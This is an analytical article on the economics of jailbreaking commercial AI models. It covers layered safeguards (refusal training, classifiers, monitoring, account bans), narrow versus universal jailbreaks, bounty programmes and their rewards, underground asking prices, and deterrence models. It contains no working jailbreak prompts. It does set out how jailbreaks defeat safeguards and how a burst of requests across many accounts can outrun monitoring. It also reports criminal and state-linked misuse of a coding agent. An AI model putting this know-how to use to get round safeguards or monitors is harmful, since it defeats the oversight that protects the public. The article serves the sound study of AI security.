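# The Economics of Attacking AI Model Safeguards: Bounties, Attack Costs and Underground Markets

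## What is being attacked, by whom, and which prices exist

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone build a weapon, break into a network or run a fraud, so the companies add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with prohibited tasks. Other people try to get past these safeguards for pay, for reputation or to commit crimes. Companies pay for reports of working attacks, criminals advertise attacks for sale, and researchers estimate what it costs to find one. These prices may or may not show how much misuse the safeguards prevent, depending on what the money buys, which in turn depends on how the safeguards work.

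### The layers of protection

Customers of a commercial model don't get a copy of it. The model runs on servers operated by the company or a cloud partner, and customers exchange text with it through a chat window or an API, which lets their own software make requests. Because every request passes through these servers, the company can check it at several points. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Engineers call this defence in depth. They expect each layer to fail sometimes and count on the others to catch what it misses. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a layer that OpenAI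 or Anthropic describes may be weaker or missing elsewhere.

Refusal training changes the model itself, using ratings from people or another AI system to teach it to decline harmful requests. Many developers also train the model on hostile prompts so that it learns to decline those too. The model learns a strong tendency to refuse, not a fixed list of forbidden topics, and it sometimes answers an oddly worded request that it would refuse if worded plainly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls these techniques "not yet sufficiently robust to prevent all misuse".

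A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers on artificial examples, generated from written rules that allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. OpenAI screens in two stages, as its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes for its September 2026 flagship model. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out which category of threat, if any, the response falls into and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. When these look suspicious, the system pauses the answer until another check finishes.

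Classifiers can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and the company chooses which mistake it prefers. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so legitimate users have some requests refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this over-blocking a "safety margin". The company made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, than for any earlier model.

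Monitoring after the fact looks for misuse that got through. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account, because some abuse is visible only in aggregate, and its investigators also watch hacker forums. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and the model reports whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. Monitoring of this sort can cut short a campaign of misuse, but by then the user already has the response that revealed it.

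The last layer acts on the customer rather than the text. A company can warn a user or restrict, suspend or close their account. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). It can switch Astra to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it judges to be higher risk. Identity checks, by contrast, can give users more access. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, security professionals who verify their identity can get help that the ordinary product withholds. Anthropic has similarly released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number of trusted partners. Accounts are therefore valuable to attackers in themselves, and criminals trade stolen ones.

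### What a jailbreak defeats and what it leaves standing

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, but companies define the term differently. In its robustness tests, OpenAI uses it for prompts that circumvent refusal training, and it tests the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. Anthropic uses it more broadly for prompts that bypass safeguards in general. The difference matters because a prompt that works on the model alone may fail against the product that customers use.

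A jailbreak consists of text, images or other input, so it can defeat only the layers that respond to such content, which are refusal training and the classifiers. Against a well-defended product, it has to beat both in the same conversation. It does not change who holds or paid for the account, or erase the company's records.

Suppose a user with an ordinary subscription asks a model for help writing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Normally the model declines or a classifier blocks the exchange. A jailbreak may get the user working code, but the company still has the conversation on its servers, and it may close the account if a later review flags it. The user then needs a new account to continue, and also a new jailbreak if the company has trained its classifiers on the first one.

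Later monitoring is a partial exception, because it too works by reading text. In self-assessment, the model that has just answered a jailbroken request evaluates the conversation with the jailbreak still in its context, so a prompt that misled it once might mislead it again. Methods that compare many conversations or look for unusual spikes in an account's activity are harder to fool with wording.

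How much the surviving layers matter depends on the crime. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping through because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives blocks and bans time to work. That reasoning is much weaker for a task that requires only one good answer.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

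A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few behaviours. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which only obtains help that falls within the safety margin and was probably harmless anyway.

A jailbreak's breadth matters to an attacker because serious harm usually takes several steps, and each step may need a different narrow jailbreak. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for every step, or sell it to people with quite different plans.

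There is no agreed threshold for "universal". OpenAI means a jailbreak that succeeds "across many different prohibited requests" without being redesigned for each, and gives no number. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. By that rule, a prompt that worked on 80% of the explosives requests and on nothing else would qualify. A company running a bounty programme may require much more, and a forum seller who advertises a universal jailbreak may have no threshold in mind.

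Breadth is also only one of the things that make a jailbreak dangerous. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4, that adds up scores on four points:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, meaning how many distinct tasks or targets the same technique works on;
- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
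- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, however broad it is. Two jailbreaks that qualify as universal can differ on all the other criteria, so there is no reason to expect them to sell for the same price.

### Jailbroken commercial models and uncensored open-weight models

An attacker can also avoid the companies' servers by using an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Most of the layers described above then disappear. The user decides whether any classifier runs, the developer sees no conversations, and there is no account to close. Timm and colleagues point out that companies hosting their own models can add defences beyond the model's safety training, whereas someone running an open-weight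 model can interfere directly with how it produces its answers.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but further training can remove it. An uncensored model is one, usually open-weight, whose refusals someone has removed or whose developer never trained it to refuse, so using it requires no jailbreak. People can also jailbreak an ordinary open-weight model that still refuses. The prompt then has to overcome only the refusal training, unless whoever runs the model has added other defences. Some people have legitimate reasons to prefer open-weight models. Timm and colleagues, for example, used several to rate their own test questions because commercial models frequently refused to do so.

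A jailbroken commercial model may be more capable than an uncensored one, but a criminal can use it only until the company blocks the technique or closes the account. The jailbreak can also make the answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Nobody can withdraw an uncensored model once it is on the user's disk, but the user has to supply or rent the computing power to run it. A seller can put either one behind a chat page with a new name, and a customer may have no easy way to tell which it is.

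### The people involved

Some attackers are outside specialists, known as red-teamers, whom companies hire to attack a model and report what they find. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks in Astra for OpenAI, which gave them a testing connection that showed at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations tested the model's safeguards. Other researchers work without a contract and hope for a bounty, a reward that a company offers for reporting a flaw that meets its published conditions. Companies often take such reports through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws, and Anthropic opened a channel there for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

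Hobbyists publish jailbreaks for the challenge and the reputation. The best known hobbyist, known as Pliny the Liberator, posts claims on social media soon after a new model appears. Such claims are often hard for outsiders to judge. When Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, with screenshots, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Other groups also use hobbyists' techniques. Timm and colleagues drew on forums, chat servers and social media for the techniques in their tests. They mostly adapted what they found, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely, but the idea behind a prompt often still works after the patch.

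Sellers on criminal forums and messaging services offer prompts, uncensored models or access to accounts. A seller can repackage a prompt that a hobbyist gave away. The customers are mostly ordinary criminals who want a phishing message, malware or a scam script but lack the skill or patience to get it from a commercial model themselves. They usually cannot test the goods before paying.

Well-funded groups, such as state intelligence services and the larger criminal organisations, can develop their own attacks. They have little reason to buy on a public forum and even less to claim a bounty, so published prices reflect almost none of their spending. The distinction between them and smaller attackers has become less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that in 2025 suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. They also write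 that by September 2026 criminal groups and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) were running similar campaigns.

### Three figures

A bounty is the sum a company offers for a jailbreak that meets its conditions. Those conditions specify the model, the domain, how many prohibited requests the jailbreak must unlock, and who may take part. The advertised figure is often a maximum, and the company pays nothing if it receives no qualifying report.

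The asking price is the price a seller advertises, whether or not anyone has paid it. It may cover a single prompt or a month's subscription to a chat service, and the advertisement may exaggerate what the buyer gets.

The measured cost of an attack is testers' estimate of the discovery cost, which is the one-off cost of the labour and computing needed to find a working jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its measure as what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a given model reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate it by trying random combinations of known techniques and calculating the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak. Where they found none, they can give only a statistical lower bound. OpenAI reports part of its search in hours of processor time. Its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal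 safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. A discovery cost applies to each jailbreak rather than each crime, because a second person can copy a finished prompt for almost nothing.

The bounty, asking price and measured cost for the same jailbreak can differ. A company bases a bounty on what an early warning is worth to it, a seller bases an asking price on what customers might pay, and a measured cost depends on the testers' methods and skill.

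## Theory: what a price can and cannot say about deterrence

The economic theory of crime starts with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), which treats an offender as someone choosing between a crime, which is a gamble, and the alternatives. The gamble's expected value is the proceeds of the crime minus the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. Suppose a burglary would bring in $1,000 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a punishment that the burglar would pay $5,000 to avoid. A burglar who is indifferent to risk would value the burglary at $500 and go ahead unless an alternative was worth more. Governments can therefore reduce crime by making conviction more likely, making punishment harsher, or improving the alternatives, such as lawful work. For someone attacking an AI model, the alternatives include other ways of committing the same crime, which makes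 it harder to infer deterrence from a price.

In this section, "marginal deterrence" means the misuse that a safeguard prevents and that would otherwise have happened. It includes fraud that an attacker gives up on, but if the attacker commits the same fraud with a different model, the safeguard gets credit only to the extent that the fraud is smaller or clumsier as a result. Economists already use the term for the effect of penalties on an offender's choice between a lesser crime and a worse one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1970, reprinted 1974) argues that penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, because a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars has no reason not to steal more. Garvie and Keeler (1994) cite this as one reason why the maximum fine is not always the best one.

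### The attacker's decision

Take an attacker who could use either a well-guarded commercial model or some alternative, such as an uncensored open-weight model or a human accomplice. Let *V* be what the guarded model's help is worth once a jailbreak works, after subtracting any jailbreak tax. The *n* users of the jailbreak share its discovery cost *C* equally. Each user also pays a cost *k* in fees and time, and faces an expected loss *L* from account bans or prosecution, calculated as in Becker by multiplying the loss by its probability. Finally, let *A* be the value of the best alternative minus its cost. The attacker uses the jailbreak if

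*V* − *C*/*n* − *k* − *L* > *A*

In a hypothetical example, the guarded model is worth $500 to a fraudster. The best alternative is worth $450 and costs $20 to use, for a net gain of $430. The jailbreak costs $10,000 to find, and *k* and *L* are zero. Without the safeguard, the fraudster would use the model and gain $500, so the safeguard can reduce their gain by at most $70, however hard it is to break. A lone fraudster would lose $9,500 by searching for the jailbreak, so they use the alternative and commit the fraud anyway. If other people share the cost, the jailbreak becomes the better option once each share drops below $70, which takes at least 143 users.

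Copying quickly lowers the discovery cost per user. If the company doubled the effort needed to find a jailbreak, the number of users needed to share the cost would rise only from 143 to 286, which is not much of an obstacle on a forum with thousands of members. The gap in value between the guarded model and the best alternative also caps the loss that the safeguard can impose on the fraudster. Raising the discovery cost to $10 million would still take only $70 from this fraudster. If somebody released a better open-weight model, worth $480 instead of $450, the cap would fall to $40 even though the safeguard had not changed.

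The same $70 is the most the fraudster would pay for a finished jailbreak. A sale at $60 would show that the buyer expected the guarded model to be worth at least $60 more to them than any alternative. It would show almost nothing about the $10,000, because the seller might have spent that much and be recovering it from many customers, or might have copied the prompt from a hobbyist for free.

Unlike the cost of finding a jailbreak, costs that fall on every user are not spread thinner when the jailbreak is copied. If each user expected to lose $30 to account bans, the advantage over the alternative would shrink to $40, and the jailbreak would need more than 250 users to be worth finding. If each expected to lose $70, no number of users would be enough. Raising the cost to each user may therefore deter jailbreaking even when a company cannot make jailbreaks expensive to find.

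A developer can also limit how long a jailbreak lasts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, extended Becker's model to a thief who finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and exploits it against one victim after another. Each theft brings in the expected loot minus an expected fine, but it may also expose the flaw, which the software's maker then repairs, ending the thefts. If the supply of similar victims is unlimited, the flaw is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that a theft exposes it. Doubling that chance halves the flaw's value, even if the police never catch anyone.

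In the invented example, each use of the jailbreak gains $70 over the alternative. With a 1% chance of exposure per use, the jailbreak lasts for 100 uses on average and is worth $7,000, so nobody would spend $10,000 looking for it. With a 0.5% chance, it is worth $14,000 and the search would be profitable. Good monitoring can therefore deter the search for jailbreaks as well as their use, but only if the company's repair stops the technique from working.

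A thief can get round this by attacking every target at once, before a patch is ready. Schechter and Smith treat this case separately because the speed of repair no longer matters. The thief worries instead that each extra target raises the risk of losing everything. If each target adds one percentage point to that risk and all hold equal loot, the thief stops at about 50 targets under their formula. A criminal with a new jailbreak could similarly send a burst of requests from many accounts in one night, and only automatic blocks and bans would act fast enough to matter.

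The result changes for an attacker whose only alternative is to give up, which makes *A* zero. A lone attacker now abandons the plan when faced with the $10,000 search, and the safeguard has prevented a crime. The safeguard can reduce this person's gain by as much as $500, instead of $70. But this also gives the attacker a stronger motive to get through it. They would pay up to $500 for a working jailbreak, so the search becomes worthwhile if 21 such people share its cost. The same safeguard may therefore do a great deal to stop a novice who has no other tools, as long as the novice cannot get a copied jailbreak, but little to stop an experienced criminal who has them.

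Some attackers' gains and losses are hard to express in money. Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists benefit from damage whether or not they get away with any loot, and that they are likely to believe they have less to lose if caught. For such attackers, *L* is small and *V* has no obvious price, so a high discovery cost may stop them only if they cannot afford it.

### The price of a working attack as a measure of security

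Software companies faced a version of this measurement problem long before anyone jailbroke language models. They could not show customers that one product was more secure than another, so customers had no reason to pay for the difference. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed offering money for flaws to measure a system's "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it.

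If a tester sells a working attack on a product for $5,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it at that price, so $5,000 is an upper bound on the cost to break the product. A company can establish a lower bound by offering $5,000 for every new flaw in its own product and repairing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less would have an incentive to collect the reward, so the cost to break is then at least $5,000. To avoid overpaying, the company can start low and raise the offer until somebody accepts. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives an example in which the reward starts at $100, rises by a dollar a day and returns to $100 after each report.

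Schechter suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but added in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The number of thefts is the *n* in the attacker's decision, and a jailbreak can be reused far more than ten times. Ozment therefore compares the unclaimed reward with the total value of everything the product protects, across all customers. For popular software, that total will nearly always exceed the reward. He still thought the measure useful, mainly because customers could use it to compare rival products, and partly because criminals have trouble turning access into cash.

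Ozment identifies two kinds of flaw that finders won't report for any reward the company is willing to pay. They would rather exploit some flaws themselves, and others sell for more on the black market. The missing reports therefore tend to concern the attacks that matter most. An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence that the safeguards are strong if few capable testers thought the programme worth entering.

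Schechter's lower bound holds only if the company has repaired every flaw it knows about, a condition that is harder to meet for jailbreaks than for ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often remove a bug by correcting the code, but a jailbreak may still work after a patch if it is reworded. If reports stop, the model may have become stronger, or the company may have stopped paying for variants.

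We cannot infer the amount of crime from the cost to break a safeguard, even if we measure that cost perfectly. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes security strength, the expected cost of finding a flaw, from security risk, which also depends on factors such as the number of potential adversaries. Bounties and paid tests help estimate strength. There may be little misuse of a model that is cheap to jailbreak if few people want what it can provide, and determined attackers may still target a much stronger model because its help is so valuable.

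The economist Rainer Böhme doubted that security flaws had a meaningful market price. In *Vulnerability markets*, a talk to the Chaos Computer Club in 2005, he described the market for them as "neither structured nor liquid", meaning that few trades were visible and no standard product had a price that outsiders could follow. He compared alternatives that might work better, including company rewards, brokers, insurance and tradable contracts.

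Brokers were private firms that bought reports of flaws and circulated them to paying subscribers. According to a passage from Böhme quoted on the blog Financial Cryptography (2006), a year's subscription cost more than ten times the reward for one report. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a subscriber receives many reports, but many subscribers also pay for each one. The finder's reward can evidently be far less than the information is worth to everyone who uses it. The same could be true when a company pays a few thousand dollars for a jailbreak and avoids a scandal.

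Böhme argued that derivatives might work better than rewards, according to the survey in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). A software derivative is a pair of tradable contracts, one paying out if someone finds a flaw by a given date and the other if nobody does. Their prices reflect traders' estimates of the odds and change as traders learn more, whereas a bounty stays at the amount the company set. An AI equivalent would be a contract on whether anyone will demonstrate a universal jailbreak of a particular model by, say, next March. Its price would give more information about the model's security than a bounty does. But it would indicate only the odds of a break, not the amount of misuse that follows, which depends on who copies the jailbreak and what else they could have used.

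### Asking prices where buyers cannot check the goods

Criminals' advertised prices are harder to interpret than rewards or contracts. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio asked why sellers on public chat channels offered stolen credit card numbers for between 50 cents and $12, even when the available balance was several thousand dollars. They concluded that buyers faced many cheats, known in the trade as rippers, who take the money and deliver nothing.

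They drew on George Akerlof's theory of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers do not. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Each seller will accept any price above their item's quality, and buyers would pay one and a half times the quality if they could see it. Every item could then be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers can't see the quality. At any price *p*, only items of quality below *p* are for sale, so their average quality is *p*/2. Buyers will therefore pay at most three-quarters of *p*, so no price satisfies both sides and nobody trades.

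Real markets seldom collapse so completely. Herley and Florêncio call the more usual outcome a ripper tax. In their example, banks block most fraud, so a genuine stolen card yields $35 on average. Cards sell for $3.50, and buyers expect to double their money on average to justify the risk. These figures are consistent only if rippers, who sell worthless cards, make 80% of the sales. The 80% follows from assumed prices and yields because nobody had measured the true rate, but there was direct evidence of widespread cheating. In one study they cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic check that every real card number passes.

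Jailbreak prompts fit the theory at least as well as card numbers do, since buyers usually can't test them before paying. Showing a buyer the prompt to prove that it works gives it away, and a screenshot is easy to fake. Suppose again that 80% of offers are worthless. The fraudster who would pay $70 for a working jailbreak should then offer an unknown seller no more than $14. In this example, an observer would be wrong to infer from a $14 price that the safeguard is cheap to defeat or that defeating it is worth very little.

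Adding up the advertisements makes the error worse. The security company Symantec counted card numbers with a total asking price of $163 million. It estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion by assuming a typical fraud loss of $350 on each card. Herley and Florêncio instead assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gave $82 million. They considered even that figure high. None of the studies they reviewed had confirmed any sale of illicit goods.

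Public markets are also left with newcomers, cheats and people selling goods they can't profit from themselves. Criminals who have found reliable partners keep dealing with them, which protects them from cheats, and groups that can exploit stolen goods don't need to advertise. Someone with a universal jailbreak that was useful for fraud would probably use it or sell it privately, so its price would never appear in an advertisement.

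All this depends on buyers having no good way to check what they are buying. Some forums hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive or keep a record of each seller's past deals. Sellers of access to a chat service can also offer a free trial, which the seller of a single prompt cannot. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) reports infiltrating a prominent Russian cybercrime market and observing criminals trade leading attack technology there, so not every underground market works like the chat channels of the 2000s. An asking price is more informative when the seller has a reputation to lose.

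### From testers' hours to an estimate of misuse

Estimating misuse from the effort a jailbreak takes also requires knowing how many attackers there are and how soon they give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to combine these, measuring effort in hours rather than dollars. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated limit. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

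Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward causing the harm. Hired testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many each tester succeeds with over time. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. Real bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their total. That added time is based on how long a separate group of testers takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

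The developer then calculates the yearly risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the damage done by each success and the average chance that an attempt succeeds. That average depends on how the chance of success grows with time invested, and on how long attackers are prepared to keep going. Without safeguards, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day gets through *r* requests in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time that the tests indicate for getting *r* requests past the safeguards. The safeguards thus slow attackers down, and risk falls because some quit before they succeed. The difference between this risk and the risk with no assistant deployed is what Clymer and colleagues call uplift. (Their printed formula for the no-assistant case contains the success curve of the unguarded assistant, which must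 be a slip, since they define a separate curve for that purpose.)

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows where the result comes from. Twenty novices a year make an attempt, and anyone who gets 90 requests answered has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days at three requests a day. Half the novices keep trying that long, which produces an average of one success a year. With safeguards, jailbreaking adds 60 days. Only one novice in ten keeps trying for the resulting 90 days, so successes fall to 0.2 a year. If there would be 0.1 successes a year with no assistant at all, the assistant's uplift is 0.9 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them.

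The estimate depends heavily on how many novices persist, which can't be measured by testing. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate it. If three novices in ten lasted for 90 days instead of one in ten, there would be 0.6 successes a year with safeguards, and the uplift would be five times as large with the same test results. The developer also has to assume that the testers are at least as skilled and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and add that this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

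When somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, every novice can copy it, so *E*(*r*) drops towards zero for all of them at once. The developer therefore has testers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, with the resources a novice would have for buying them on the dark web. It also buys jailbreaks from black markets when the price falls below what a novice might spend, though it would meet the same rippers as any other customer. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, and the developer had promised to respond within one month. That margin depends on the assumption that news of the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers.

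Clymer and colleagues largely leave out displacement, in which novices give up on the guarded assistant and use something else. They assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant, but take longer. If the safeguards in the example were so strong that no novice ever got 90 answers, the formula would give zero successes a year, fewer than the 0.1 expected with no assistant at all. In practice, a blocked novice would turn to other tools, so the risk with safeguards should never be lower than the risk those tools create.

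How much this matters depends on how good the other tools are. Suppose the same novices could download an open-weight model and achieve 0.7 successes a year with it. The safeguards appeared to prevent 0.8 successes a year by cutting the figure from 1 to 0.2. If blocked novices can switch to the open-weight model, the safeguards prevent at most 0.3 successes a year (1 minus 0.7).

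## What companies pay for jailbreaks

Bounties are the easiest of these prices to observe because companies publish them. OpenAI would not pay for jailbreaks in 2023, but by July 2026 it was offering $50,000 for one. The rise in rewards is hard to interpret, though, because companies also kept changing what a tester had to do to earn a bounty.

### From no reward to $50,000

OpenAI's first public bounty programme, in 2023, paid for flaws in the company's software but excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic began offering money for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, it would pay up to $15,000 for a new one that worked in a high-risk area such as weapons of mass destruction or hacking, and would count a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. Anthropic was partly keeping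 a promise, because it had signed voluntary commitments to the White House that include making it easier for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024).

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 and limited the offer to jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). The test closed on May 18, and four days later the company moved participants to another private programme, for the new Claude Opus 4. It also asked people to report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they came across on social media or forums, but did not mention a reward. By mid-2026 Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to a fixed set of biology questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical review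 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

OpenAI started paying for jailbreaks in July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the bounty's questions on biology and chemistry. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes but also required that the winning prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation system. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize.

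On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the main reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Someone testing GPT-5.5 could now earn twice as much as a tester in 2025 for getting half as many answers. OpenAI gave no reason for the increase and mentioned no winners. It may have found that $25,000 attracted too few good reports and raised the reward in response, as in Ozment's bug auction, where the reward rises until somebody accepts it. A more capable new model can't fully explain the increase, because the higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5, which testers had been attacking since the spring.

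Anthropic's newest programme, announced on June 30, 2026, is a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic mentioned no reward in the announcement or in its later description of the programme, so it may not pay for these reports. The May 2026 rules of its public bounty for software flaws exclude jailbreaks and give finders an email address instead.

| Announced | System under attack | Task | Top reward |
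|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's unreleased safeguards | A set number of questions in high-risk areas | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public demonstration | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers | Universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
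| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five biology questions without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks | None announced |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's set biology challenge | $50,000 |

Apart from the February 2025 demonstration, every paid offer in the table was open only to people the company had invited or approved. Public programmes generally exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a public bounty for safety problems, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that it doesn't cover a model merely producing forbidden content. The same review says Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but also excludes jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, compared seven developers in July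 2025 and found that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, and that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks.

### What the testers earned

Anthropic has published the most about how much work its rewards bought. Its first large test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used a prototype of its classifiers. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. A single jailbreak had to work on all ten, and nobody found one. The full $15,000 reward would have come to about $5 for each hour the group spent. Anthropic did not consider the tested prototype practical to sell, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

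Anthropic then built a version of the system that refused few harmless questions and needed about 24% more computing power than the model alone. Against 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic put this kind of system on a public website for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company offered no prize at first, but after two days it announced $10,000 for the first entrant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

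The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the system and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Nobody passed the last level in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company also paid the two entrants who had missed the advertised prizes, bringing total payouts to $55,000. The filter had stopped more than 95% of automated attacks, but people who could keep adjusting their attacks got past it in less than a week.

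Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge earned an average of about $15 an hour, or $8 counting only the advertised prizes, and 335 of them earned nothing. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Salia Asanova, from the team that won $20,000, praised the "high return on investment for collaborative efforts". Anthropic's own return was high, since consultants charging $100 an hour would have billed $370,000 for the same time.

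Anthropic acknowledges that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. With a real product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers on what it learned.

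Another outside bounty tested the cyber safeguards on Fable 5. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media, citing the model's system card, reported that they made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked only on a specific task. That is roughly 500 hours per narrow jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, so the bounty's result depended partly on who was testing. Anthropic does not expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks, but it wants to make finding them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

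### Whether the reward is worth the time

A tester who works only for money should enter a bounty programme if

*p* × *R* > *h* × *w*

where *p* is the chance of being paid, *R* is the reward, *h* is the number of hours the attempt will take and *w* is what the tester could earn per hour elsewhere. With a reward of $25,000, a 5% chance of being paid and an hourly rate of $100, the expected reward is $1,250, which justifies 12.5 hours of work. OpenAI's increase to $50,000 would justify 25 hours. Neither is long for learning how an unfamiliar set of classifiers behaves and then finding one prompt that defeats all of them.

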